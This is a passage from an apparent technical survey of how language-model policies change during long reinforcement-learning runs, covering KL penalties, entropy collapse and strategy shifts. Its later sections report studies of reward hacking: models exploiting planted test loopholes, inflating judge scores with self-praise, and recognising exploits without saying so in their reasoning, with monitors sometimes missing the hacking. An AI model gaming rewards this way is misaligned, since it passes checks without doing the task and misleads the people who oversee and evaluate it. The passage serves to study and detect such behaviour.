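The spread of the gap across problems also matters, because the penalty restrains a hack only where the model has an honest alternative that scores nearly as well. Suppose honest attempts always solve four fifths of the problems and never solve the rest, while a hack always works. The average gap is still 0.2, but it is 0 on most problems and 1 on the others. With b = 0.05, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of hacking by about 485 million. The policy then hacks on almost every problem it cannot solve honestly, or about 20 percent of rollouts instead of 0.5 percent.

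GRPO can weaken the penalty further, because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group with fifteen scores of 0.8 and one of 1.0, this turns the gap of 0.2 into 4.1, and it would do the same to a gap of 0.02. A penalty weight large enough to contain the hack under raw rewards may therefore be too small under GRPO. *Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training research agents, leaves out the division because it would magnify small fluctuations in the judge's scores.

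Even where the limit holds, some hacking remains. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a step of 512 rollouts contains about 2.6 hacks on average. If the developers later lower the penalty, hacking starts from a rate about fifty times that of the reference model.

### Reference resets

A *reference reset* replaces the reference model with the current policy. The divergence drops to zero, and the hack's current share becomes its new reference share. If the policy is then trained to its new optimum, the odds of hacking rise by the same factor again.

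With b = 0.05, hacking occurs in about 0.5 percent of rollouts after one phase, 23 percent after two and 94 percent after three. Running n phases at weight b leads to the same policy as running one phase at weight b/n, so three phases at 0.05 are equivalent to one at about 0.017. Resets can therefore undo the limit completely, even though the reward and the penalty's weight stay the same. The R1-Zero run had about 25 scheduled resets, but each would have had less effect if its 400-step phases ended well short of their optima, as they may have.

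Resets have a practical use because the KL term can come to dominate the training objective, so that the policy hardly changes. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on prolonged training of a small reasoning model, even though their KL weight was only 0.0001. At the optimum the formula describes, that weight is so small that a reward gap of 0.001 would raise a hack from one in 10,000 rollouts to more than half. During training, however, the size of the penalty also depends on how the program estimates the divergence. Their estimate is x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference probability divided by the current one. If x is 1,000, the estimate is about 992, so a few such cases could produce a large penalty even at this weight.

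*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a theoretical reason. It constructs a problem on which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE then raises the average reward at every step, yet the best response becomes extremely rare before it recovers. If ε is the accepted shortfall from the best reward, both the rarity of the best response and the number of steps needed to get that close grow exponentially with 1/√ε. The paper calls this *coverage collapse*. It happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty to the base model. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has almost vanished.

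With resets, the policy still improves over many phases even when the penalty is strong in every phase. The paper proves that if each phase ends close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts the policy's probability of giving a best response never falls below half the base model's.

This helps when training a rare skill. But "best" here means best according to the training reward, so if the top-scoring response is a hack, the theorem also guarantees that the hack survives.

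### How training uses up variety

Entropy falls in many runs although the reward does not depend on entropy. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the fall to the policy's choices of individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that at some point in a response the policy picks token A 90 percent of the time and token B 10 percent of the time. Rewarding A makes the policy slightly more predictable, and rewarding B makes it less predictable. By the paper's formula, the effect of rewarding B is nine times as large, but A comes up nine times as often. If the two tokens do equally well, the effects cancel exactly.

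Entropy falls if the word a model already prefers does better than the alternative, and a capable model tends to prefer words that lead to higher reward. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, use a different derivation to reach the same conclusion, that the change in entropy depends on the correlation between a word's probability and its advantage. They add that a base model whose preferences already match the reward will lose entropy even if every update uses fresh rollouts.

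The loss then reinforces itself, because once A's probability has risen to 97 percent, B appears in only 3 percent of attempts and training has fewer chances to reward it. GRPO makes this worse because it gives every word in a successful attempt the same credit, and the policy already favoured most of those words.

When entropy is low, the policy rarely tries new strategies, and training can only compare attempts that occur. Strategies that require several unusual choices become rare fastest. If a strategy requires three such choices and each becomes ten times rarer, the strategy becomes a thousand times rarer. More groups of attempts at the same prompt also receive uniform scores, so the gradient shrinks.

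A policy can freeze in this way at any level of skill. It stops changing because it no longer samples alternatives to its current strategy, which may simply be the one that had an early lead. Lock-in can preserve an honest policy as well as a bad one, because a model that never samples a hack will not learn to hack.

A low entropy reading is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks, because charts usually show an average over all words. For example, a policy might choose between equations and enumeration with equal probability at the start of each answer, then write 1,000 words without any further uncertainty. The first choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the average per word is about 0.0007. On a chart this policy would look collapsed, even though it uses both strategies equally often and either could still become more common.

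### Keeping entropy up

Researchers have developed several remedies, mostly because they want their models to keep improving:

- DAPO uses a wider clipping limit for increases in probability than for decreases (0.28 against 0.2), so a rare word can gain more in each round of updates.
- An entropy bonus adds a reward for varied output.
- STARE gives 10 percent more weight to the most surprising tenth of the words in successful attempts, but only while average entropy is below a target of 0.3.
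- Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, adjust the balance between successes and failures. More weight on successes lowers entropy and more weight on failures raises it, so a controller can steer entropy towards a target, much as a thermostat regulates temperature.

A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, is less effective. In NVIDIA's experiments it delayed the loss of entropy without preventing it.

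Too much correction is also harmful. When Luo and colleagues doubled the weight on the surprising words and removed the entropy target, training diverged. Yang and colleagues found that some methods designed for training on older rollouts sent entropy out of control when every update used fresh ones.

These remedies prevent a policy from freezing at a mediocre strategy, but they also leave room for drift by keeping rival strategies in the rollouts, where training can reinforce them. A developer who relies on low entropy to keep a model honest loses that protection by adopting any of these remedies.

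### What happened in long runs

Four of the works already mentioned followed policies through extended training or tried to rescue that training. For each, the table gives the size of a step and what the researchers tracked.

| Work | Rollouts per step | Reported length | Tracked besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | 4,096 for most of training | Eight successive runs | Entropy, KL divergence, response length |
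| Luo and colleagues | 512 | 5,000 steps | Entropy, response length, counts of reflection words |
| Yang and colleagues | 4,096 | More than 1,000 steps | Entropy |
| Tang and colleagues | 512 | 25 steps | Entropy, KL divergence, response length, tool calls by type |

None of the four papers reports in its main results the share of rollouts that used a given strategy. They show whether performance and variety stay stable, which is only indirect evidence of whether the model keeps solving problems the same way.

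Luo and colleagues give the clearest case of a policy that stopped improving too early. They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model for 5,000 steps with an enhanced version of GRPO that had no KL penalty. Its entropy approached zero during the first 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 peaked at about step 1,000 and then stayed flat. With STARE, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy was still rising at step 5,000. In their main results for this model, the baseline scored 37.1 percent on AIME 2024 and STARE scored 44.2 percent.

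A model with the same starting weights could evidently do better, so the long plateau did not mean that the baseline had found the best available policy. It is unclear whether the baseline used one method throughout those 4,000 steps or moved between methods that work equally well. Luo and colleagues counted words associated with reflection and self-correction and found them more often under STARE. These words indicate a style of reasoning but don't identify the strategy, because a model can check its work while using any of several strategies.

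Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model and also found that the entropy of their GRPO baseline dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps. The baseline's performance then declined, whereas the baseline in the STARE experiment stayed level. EntroPIC held entropy at 0.1 and reached an average accuracy of 58.7 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.2 percent for GRPO. The matching step count is probably a coincidence, because by step 1,000 Yang and colleagues had used about 4.1 million rollouts and Luo and colleagues about 0.5 million.

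When a policy loses entropy may matter more than how much it has left at the end. Petrenko and colleagues compared checkpoints from many runs and found that accuracy rose with the total entropy the policy had experienced so far. Runs that had similar entropy for most of training and differed only in the last steps performed about the same. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that entropy matters mainly because it allows discoveries, since losing entropy late leaves earlier discoveries intact.

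Tang and colleagues tried to reverse an entropy collapse in an agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Late in training, the agent's entropy fell sharply while its reward stayed flat. They went back to the checkpoint at step 20, restored the optimiser's state (its running averages of past gradients), and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the new branch had a higher validation score than the original.

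The two branches started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is good evidence that the model could learn more than it had at the original plateau. But Tang and colleagues changed two settings at once, and the final model had only 25 steps of training, or 12,800 attempts, not counting the abandoned branch. They attribute the plateau to the agent repeating a narrow set of research behaviours, and their closest measurement of this is the number of calls to each tool. Average calls per attempt rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, but the permitted number of rounds also tripled over that period. Call counts also don't measure how much the agent's lines of research differ.

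NVIDIA's training was the most extensive, using about 16,000 GPU-hours, and it depended on repeated intervention. The team trained the model on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles, and added instruction following from the third run. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, they often reset the reference policy and the optimiser, and sometimes changed the data, the reward or the maximum response length. The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher on mathematics and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles than the starting model.

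This shows that a policy can keep improving long after its first plateau. It cannot show whether the policy would have kept its strategy under constant conditions, because conditions changed so often. The length of training is also uncertain. The paper mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs is about 500 hours. Even 100,000 steps would leave only 18 seconds per step, which is hard to reconcile with 4,096 long responses per rollout step.

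### Breakdown and changes of strategy

A settled policy may also change because something in the training process has failed. The new behaviour can then arise without a reward advantage, so neither the growth equation nor the KL optimum would predict it.

Rounding can also speed up the loss of entropy. Training programs commonly store a model's outputs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. At a log-probability of −5, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart. GRPO and similar methods use the ratio of a word's new and old probabilities, which rounding can then distort by up to about 3 percent. Petrenko and colleagues prove that these errors raise the ratio on average. Words that are gaining probability therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early, while words that are losing it reach the lower limit too late. This is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment, and entropy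 falls faster as a result. Computing the outputs and ratios in full precision removes the problem. Some of a policy's apparent convergence may therefore be an effect of the number format.

Training can also fail because a fast inference program usually generates the rollouts while a separate training program computes the gradient. The two programs round differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities for the same text. The training program therefore treats the rollouts as samples from a slightly different policy than the one that produced them, and the errors can accumulate because each update builds on the last.

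*Mixture-of-experts* models are especially vulnerable. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each word. If two experts have almost the same router score, a tiny rounding difference can change the selection, and the word's probability may jump. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that failed on one or a few GPUs, links catastrophic collapse in these models to methods that compute a separate probability ratio for each word. According to the book, GSPO prevents this collapse. GSPO averages the ratio over the whole response, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

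Agents that use tools also break down. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Tang and colleagues trained an agent partly to imitate a stronger model, allowing it 75 rounds of tool use from the start. Its validation score fell as training continued, even though the imitation loss kept improving. Without a record of what the agent was doing, we cannot tell whether it had adopted a worse strategy or was carrying out the old one badly.

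In principle, several signs distinguish a reward-driven change of strategy from a numerical breakdown. If the reward is driving the change, the training reward should hold steady or rise, the outputs should remain competent, and the change should recur when someone repeats the run from the same checkpoint in higher precision. A numerical breakdown should usually lower the reward, and it should disappear or move to a different step when the number format or the inference program changes.

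Some cases remain hard to classify. In NVIDIA's third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. That looks like breakdown, but the team had not yet penalised unfinished responses. If repeated answers still earned full reward, the model may have drifted between two behaviours that scored the same. The team then introduced a penalty for unfinished responses, which made responses modestly shorter.

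The end of the first run is ambiguous for a different reason. When the team extended the run, scores on Codeforces competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and resetting the reference policy and the optimiser restored progress. Recovery after discarding the optimiser's state suggests that training had broken down. But the reset also removed the accumulated KL penalty, and that would have made it easier for the policy to change strategy.

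## Shifts between different ways of solving the task

Three groups of researchers sorted rollouts by method and counted them, which the teams behind those long runs did not do. They used tasks where the reward checks the final answer and several honest methods can reach it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tracked the format of solutions to school mathematics questions. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) tracked styles of reasoning in a model that had first imitated a stronger one. *Select and Improve* tracked two methods of solving artificial arithmetic problems.

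| Study | Parameters | Length of run | Rollouts | Seeds | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 150 million and 1 billion | 10 epochs | About 600,000 | Not stated | Convergence on one format |
| Chen and colleagues, logic puzzles | 1.5 billion | 125 steps | 128,000 | Not stated | Early loss of one style |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | 1.5 billion | 150 steps | 153,600 | Not stated | Late return of an earlier style, possibly a shift |
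| *Select and Improve* | 1.5 billion | 500 to 1,000 steps | 128,000 to 256,000 | 3 | Early sorting by problem type |

The rollout counts are estimates from the published settings. The last estimate assumes that a batch size of 32 means 32 problems with eight attempts each.

### Convergence on one format

Developers of open models rarely disclose their pretraining data, so it is usually impossible to say where a model's habits came from. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on mathematical text and on collections of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format:

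- TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that always have the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language.

A program then classified each answer by searching for the function name or the tags, and counted answers with neither as ordinary language. The researchers trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

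A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three collections, switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first epoch (one pass through the questions), when its accuracy also rose fastest. Zhao and colleagues report no change of format in the remaining nine epochs. This is good evidence of convergence but not of an attractor, because the other formats had almost disappeared from the rollouts. With a KL penalty ten times as large, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, but TinyGSM dominated and the final accuracy was similar.

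Training also refined the dominant format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone increasingly copied the question into a comment at the top of the function and settled on one kind of quotation mark. Its accuracy improved without a change in strategy.

Which format a model would converge on was harder to predict than whether it would converge. Zhao and colleagues compared two small models pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. Before reinforcement learning, the four-pass model used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62 percent of its answers and the TinyGSM format for 28 percent, but it converged on TinyGSM within an epoch. The eight-pass model started with similar shares, and TinyGSM was again the more accurate format, yet this model converged on OpenMathInstruct1. Its accuracy dropped during the change, degraded further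 near the end of training, and ended below the four-pass model's.

The larger models converged on different formats. A billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections converged on ordinary language, even though this had been its least common format and TinyGSM had been more accurate at the start. So the format that was initially most common or most accurate did not always become dominant.

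A format that starts out less accurate can become dominant if the model improves at it faster during training. This may explain the result for the larger model, which Zhao and colleagues think was better able to answer correctly in ordinary language. It is a poor explanation for the result of the small model whose accuracy fell. That result may have been due to chance, and repeating the run with several seeds would help show whether the extra pretraining data was responsible.

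The late decline in that run looks more like a partial collapse within the chosen format than another shift, since Zhao and colleagues do not report a return to TinyGSM. A policy can therefore settle on a strategy and still get worse at carrying it out.

With GRPO, the small model pretrained on all three collections seemed about to converge on ordinary language, then suddenly switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy dropped during the switch and recovered once the model had converged. The share of outputs in each format was still changing when the switch came, so the model did not abandon a settled policy. But anyone who had stopped the run just before the switch would have misjudged which format the model would converge on. The drop in accuracy also suggests that unstable training contributed, because a steady shift to a better format should raise the average reward.

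A third method, expert iteration, produced only a modest trend towards TinyGSM. In each round, the researchers collected the current model's correct answers and used them to retrain the original model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that restarting from the original model each time slowed convergence. This fits Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' finding that progress towards a takeover can accumulate in the weights, because each restart discards that progress.

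### A style that came back late

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on fewer than 800 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. These solutions are long and conversational, with frequent rechecking of steps. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, using 1,024 rollouts per step and no KL penalty.

They classified each response by a few words. For logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, the categories were:

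- responses that start with "Okay" and contain "wait";
- responses that start with "Okay" and do not contain "wait";
- all other responses.

For mathematics problems, starting with "Okay" or "Alright" marked a response as the imitated long style. Starting with a phrase such as "To determine" or "To find" marked it as the pretrained style, because the instruction-tuned version of the same model most often starts its responses that way.

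On the logic puzzles, the "wait" pattern disappeared abruptly between steps 20 and 40, while the advantages in the rollouts were rising sharply. This may be because responses longer than 4,096 tokens scored zero even if their answers were correct, so a model that kept rechecking its work risked getting no reward. In a published sample from the start of training, the model tries one assumption after another and runs out of space. In a sample from step 125, it goes through the statements more directly and gives the right answer, although it asserts that one character is a knight without deriving it. These samples suggest that the method changed along with the vocabulary, but two responses are weak evidence. The change also came too early in the run for the policy to have been settled for long.

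The mathematics run is more relevant to late drift. Chen and colleagues describe the step-50 checkpoint as close to convergence and say its outputs still had the imitated style. After step 100, the pretrained style reappeared, but accuracy on 500 test problems changed little, from 55.4 percent at step 100 to 58.0 percent at step 150. That difference of 13 problems could be due to chance.

Of the runs in the table, this one comes closest to a shift after a settled period. Whether it counts as one depends on how many steps make a period settled and on whether the pretrained style overtook the others. Chen and colleagues say only that the pretrained style re-emerged, not that it overtook the others.

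The return cannot be due to a KL penalty, because the run had none. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning switches a model's style temporarily and leaves its older habits intact. Another of their runs supports this. When they fine-tuned the model on 50,000 long solutions instead of 690, the structure of its outputs stayed stable through 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy in mathematics was no better, at 57.2 percent.

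The timing of the return may partly reflect how it was measured. Chen and colleagues took rollouts from different training steps and identified the words that were least likely under the initial policy. These words appeared near the end of the response early in training and near the beginning later. The proposed explanation is that the reward provides little information about which opening is better until the model can reliably finish an answer. A classifier based on opening words would then detect a change late, and the model's reasoning might have begun to change well before step 100. The model could equally have changed its opening and kept the same method.

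### Different strategies for different problems

A third style in the mathematics run, which resembled short textbook solutions, still made up about 20 percent of responses after the shares stabilised. The published classification rules do not include a short style, so this is probably the "all other responses" category. The average does not show whether the model used this style equally often on every problem or only on certain ones.

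In the experiments of *Select and Improve*, the model matched its methods to the type of problem. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers, so the model cannot simply rely on familiar calculations. In *evaluation* problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In *inversion* problems, it receives the result and must find the starting number. In both types, it can reason forwards from the first operation or backwards from the last. Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion, although either can in principle solve both.

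The researchers first taught a model both methods, assigned to problems at random. They then trained it with GRPO on harder problems with six to nine operations. Within about 40 steps, the model had learned to reason forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. Its accuracy on the harder problems rose from 47.0 to 95.7 percent, and all three seeds gave similar results. Models that had learned only forward reasoning reached 58.3 percent, and those that had learned only backward reasoning reached 50.8 percent. The accuracy of the model with both methods kept improving well after it had learned which method to use on each type of problem, as it became better at carrying out each method.

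When evaluation problems made up 90 percent of the training problems, forward reasoning rose to about 90 percent of rollouts. The model had matched each method to its type of problem, so the average share of each method followed the mix of problems. On a chart of those averages, forward reasoning would seem to be displacing backward reasoning. If a developer switched such a model from an even mix to this one mid-run, the share of forward reasoning would jump from 50 to 90 percent without any change in the policy.

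These results are compatible with the convergence that Zhao and colleagues found. Any of their formats can express the solution to any GSM8K question, so one format may be best for almost all the questions. In the arithmetic task, by contrast, each method earns more reward on one of the two types of problem. Also, when one method's average share is close to 100 percent, the policy can't be sorting many problems between methods, whereas an average of 20 or 50 percent could hide a lot of sorting.

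Sorting may also depend on the training settings. At five times the learning rate, three of four configurations of the model with both methods ended with rewards of 51 to 54 percent, roughly what a single method achieves. Those runs may have converged on one method for every problem, but the paper reports only their rewards.

Averages can hide opposite changes in chess as well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on human games and then used GRPO on chess puzzles. They tested whether reinforcement learning had only sharpened the earlier policy, which would make each move's new probability proportional to its old probability raised to some power α. An α above 1 shifts probability towards the moves that were already most likely. The best overall α rose during training, but the formula fitted only moderately well,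 and the best α varied considerably between positions.

Over the first 750 steps, training on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. Training on hard puzzles raised some correct moves from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already preferred. A single move is not a strategy as defined here, but the measurement problem is the same.

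### Response length and tool use

Developers often track response length and the number of tool calls because both are easy to count. In their survey, Hu and colleagues describe a two-stage pattern from earlier studies, in which responses first shorten while the model acquires basic skills, then lengthen as it learns to plan. If a run stopped when responses were near their shortest, short responses might look like the model's settled behaviour.

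Runs that start from a supervised model do not all follow this pattern. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images and videos. Response length fell rapidly as the model stopped using tools it did not need, then levelled off. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model's responses stayed between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens throughout reinforcement learning, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5 to 88.3 percent. A smaller model's responses roughly doubled in length during the last stage, but the developers had just raised the length limit.

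Tool use changes in equally varied ways. *PRIOR* (2026) applied one reinforcement learning recipe to three models previously trained on examples with few, a moderate number of, or many tool calls. Among rollouts that used a tool, the average number of calls stayed near 1.1 in the first model and fell from 2.4 to 1.6 in the second. In the third, it dropped slightly from about four and then fluctuated between 2.3 and 3.5, without a clear fall and recovery. Although the first model's average stayed flat, the share of its rollouts that used any tool rose to about 75 percent over the same run.

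The supervised examples evidently matter, but the studies disagree about how. *ASTER* (2026) compared models that had learned from examples with at most one tool call, at most five, or at least nine. The last group reached the highest accuracy after reinforcement learning, although it had the fewest examples, and the paper concludes that examples with many calls lead to more persistent tool use. *PRIOR* found that such examples do not necessarily make a model keep choosing to use tools. Its three models kept their original order in the number of calls per tool-using rollout. But after reinforcement learning, the models that had started with moderate or heavy tool use still performed worse with tools than without them. A behavior learned in supervised training can thus persist through reinforcement learning even when the model would do better without it.

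## Reward hacking that appears late in training

In the experiments on formats and styles, every competing method was a legitimate way to reach the answer. A policy can also switch to a strategy that earns the reward without doing the task, and in some runs this happens only after a hundred or more steps of real improvement at the task.

The general pattern is older than today's reasoning models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold reward, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold reward with

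R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone. The decline in this formula is smooth, and it depends on how far the policy has moved and not on the number of steps.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) also reports sudden changes. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car merging onto a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of traffic. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are hard to rule out by design. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true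 reward. If the agent can adopt any stochastic policy, this holds only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

Later experiments with language models showed the same rise and fall of the gold reward, and in some of them hacking also depended on capability. When Beigi and colleagues trained three sizes of one model under the same conditions, the final hacking rate was 8 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent with 7 billion and 65 percent with 14 billion. But as in the motorway example, these comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't show when a single policy will change during its own training.

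Hacking can appear late in a run for at least three reasons:

- Late discovery: the policy almost never produces the hack, so training has nothing to reinforce.
- Slow growth: the policy already produces the hack and earns reward for it, but the hack's share of rollouts rises slowly from a low base.
- Honest gains that run out: the policy can still raise its reward by getting better at the task, and the hack takes over when that improvement stops.

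### A takeover after step 160

The main run by Beigi and colleagues is the most detailed record of reward hacking taking over late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model, with GRPO on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the fraction of proxy tests passed, so an incomplete solution earned partial credit. They planted three weaknesses in these tests and did not mention them in the prompt.

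The proxy pass rate climbed to 86 percent, while the gold pass rate peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. Sustained hacking, meaning a hacking rate of at least 25 percent, began near step 164, and the rate approached its ceiling of about 65 percent by the end of training.

The gold pass rate had therefore been falling for about 60 steps when hacking became common. Meanwhile, a growing number of solutions passed the proxy tests but only part of the full set. Many were probably honest attempts that overfit the incomplete tests. A developer who ran the full tests regularly would have seen a problem well before the hacking rate reached 25 percent.

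The run is also not a clear example of a policy changing after it had settled. The share of hacks may have been low and steady for a long time, but the share of fully correct solutions rose until about step 100 and then declined.

Late discovery is unlikely to explain the hacking in this run. In the list-sorting example, the model submitted an exploit at step 40, more than 120 steps before sustained hacking began. The exploit was available early, at least on that problem, but took a long time to spread.

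### Signs before the takeover

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise hacks before it used them often. At each checkpoint they showed it the same problems and solutions, some of which were hacks. They asked it whether each solution did the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and whether some mechanism would let it pass those tests without doing the task. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5.

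The model's ability to assess correctness crossed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, its ability to predict what the proxy would accept at about step 47, and its ability to reason about exploits at about step 103. Measurements of the model's internal activations put each crossing four to seven steps earlier.

The model's stated view of hacks changed over the same period. At step 40, it described 82 percent of the sample hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200, it did so for 14 percent, and in 74 percent of cases it acknowledged that the output was wrong. So the model got better at telling hacks from solutions while using hacks more often. In about a third of the cases where it recognized an exploit mechanism when asked directly, its reasoning during training had shown no sign of that recognition.

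The researchers used the answers to compute a probe score, which is the share of sample hacks on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. They then took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and sorted them by this score and by their current hacking rate. The table gives the average hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Probe score | Hacking now under 5% | Hacking now 5–15% | Hacking now 15–30% |
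|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5 percent of the time but had a high probe score were hacking an average of 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score reached only 25 percent. In this experiment, the current hacking rate alone predicted later hacking poorly.

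The jump from under 5 to 37 percent is steeper than the averaged curve, on which hacking took about 16 steps to go from 25 to 40 percent. The two may still be consistent, because when hacking starts to climb at different steps in different runs, the average rises more gently than any single run.

The forecast warrants caution. Nearby checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so 200 checkpoints amount to fewer than 200 independent tests. The score also requires example hacks to show the model. The researchers had these because they had planted the weaknesses, but a developer who doesn't know about a loophole cannot build this probe for it. The questions also point the model towards a mismatch between the tests and the task, so a high score shows that the model can explain a hack when asked about it.

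The score doesn't directly predict the hacking rate in other models either. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score in the comparison of model families, 0.82, but hacked only 48 percent of the time. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

An intervention provides better evidence that these abilities contribute to hacking. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary programming problems barely changed (61 to 59 percent). But more solutions failed the proxy tests, so the intervention did not simply turn hacks into honest solutions. All of this evidence comes from programming tasks with known loopholes and runs of at most a few hundred steps.

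In separate branches from step 180, Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward, and hacking faded and returned.

### Late discovery under a biased judge

The evidence for late discovery is stronger when the reward comes from a language model acting as judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on instruction following and health questions. One judge scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the gold reward. Each run rewarded the same single feature throughout.

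The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature each passed a threshold. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The bonus thresholds correspond to about 16 to 24 percent of all responses having the feature, close to the 25 percent that Beigi and colleagues used.

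| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
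| Instructions | Blessing phrases | None | – |
| Health | Fixed structure | None | – |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds that a bad one does. At 0.53, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in bad ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it. Where the ratio was about 1, training for quality did not discourage the feature.

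Within each task, runs with lower ratios always had later onsets. This order does not fully hold across the two tasks, because the run with the highest ratio had a later onset than two of the health runs. Six runs of one small model are also weak evidence for a general rule. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, and it resembles what happened in the text game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where training on the usual tool made use of the rarely needed one even rarer.

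The two self-praise runs come closest to the case that should worry a developer. The rewards stayed constant, and hacking did not pass the thresholds in the first 450 steps. It then spread quickly, passing the strictest thresholds only 6 or 14 steps after the most lenient. Someone who stopped either run at step 400 would have reported no hacking. The health model trained with the self-praise bias ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, below both the untrained model (42.8) and a model trained without the bias (47.4).

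In the two settings where no hacking appeared, Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare on those tasks and might have emerged with many more training steps. This is untested, and the features might never have taken hold.

The fixed-structure run shows slow growth after discovery. The feature took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent prevalence, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Under the growth equation, a larger reward gap should speed up a takeover, so something else must have limited the speed. The likely limit is the model's ability to produce the structure, which is treated as given in the equation. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the structure only 66 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent or more for the others.

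Late hacking of this kind is hard to see in individual responses. A language-model monitor that read three responses at each of 16 steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early and late checkpoints found it in all six, probably because a closing remark praising the answer looks harmless unless the reader can see that it has become routine.

### Habits that spread under a learned reward model

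Learned reward models tend to have many small biases instead of a single planted one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps of 512 rollouts each on two tasks that no program can check. In the first, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the second, it wrote short stories, scored by a reward model fitted to human preferences. Outside benchmarks served as the gold measure.

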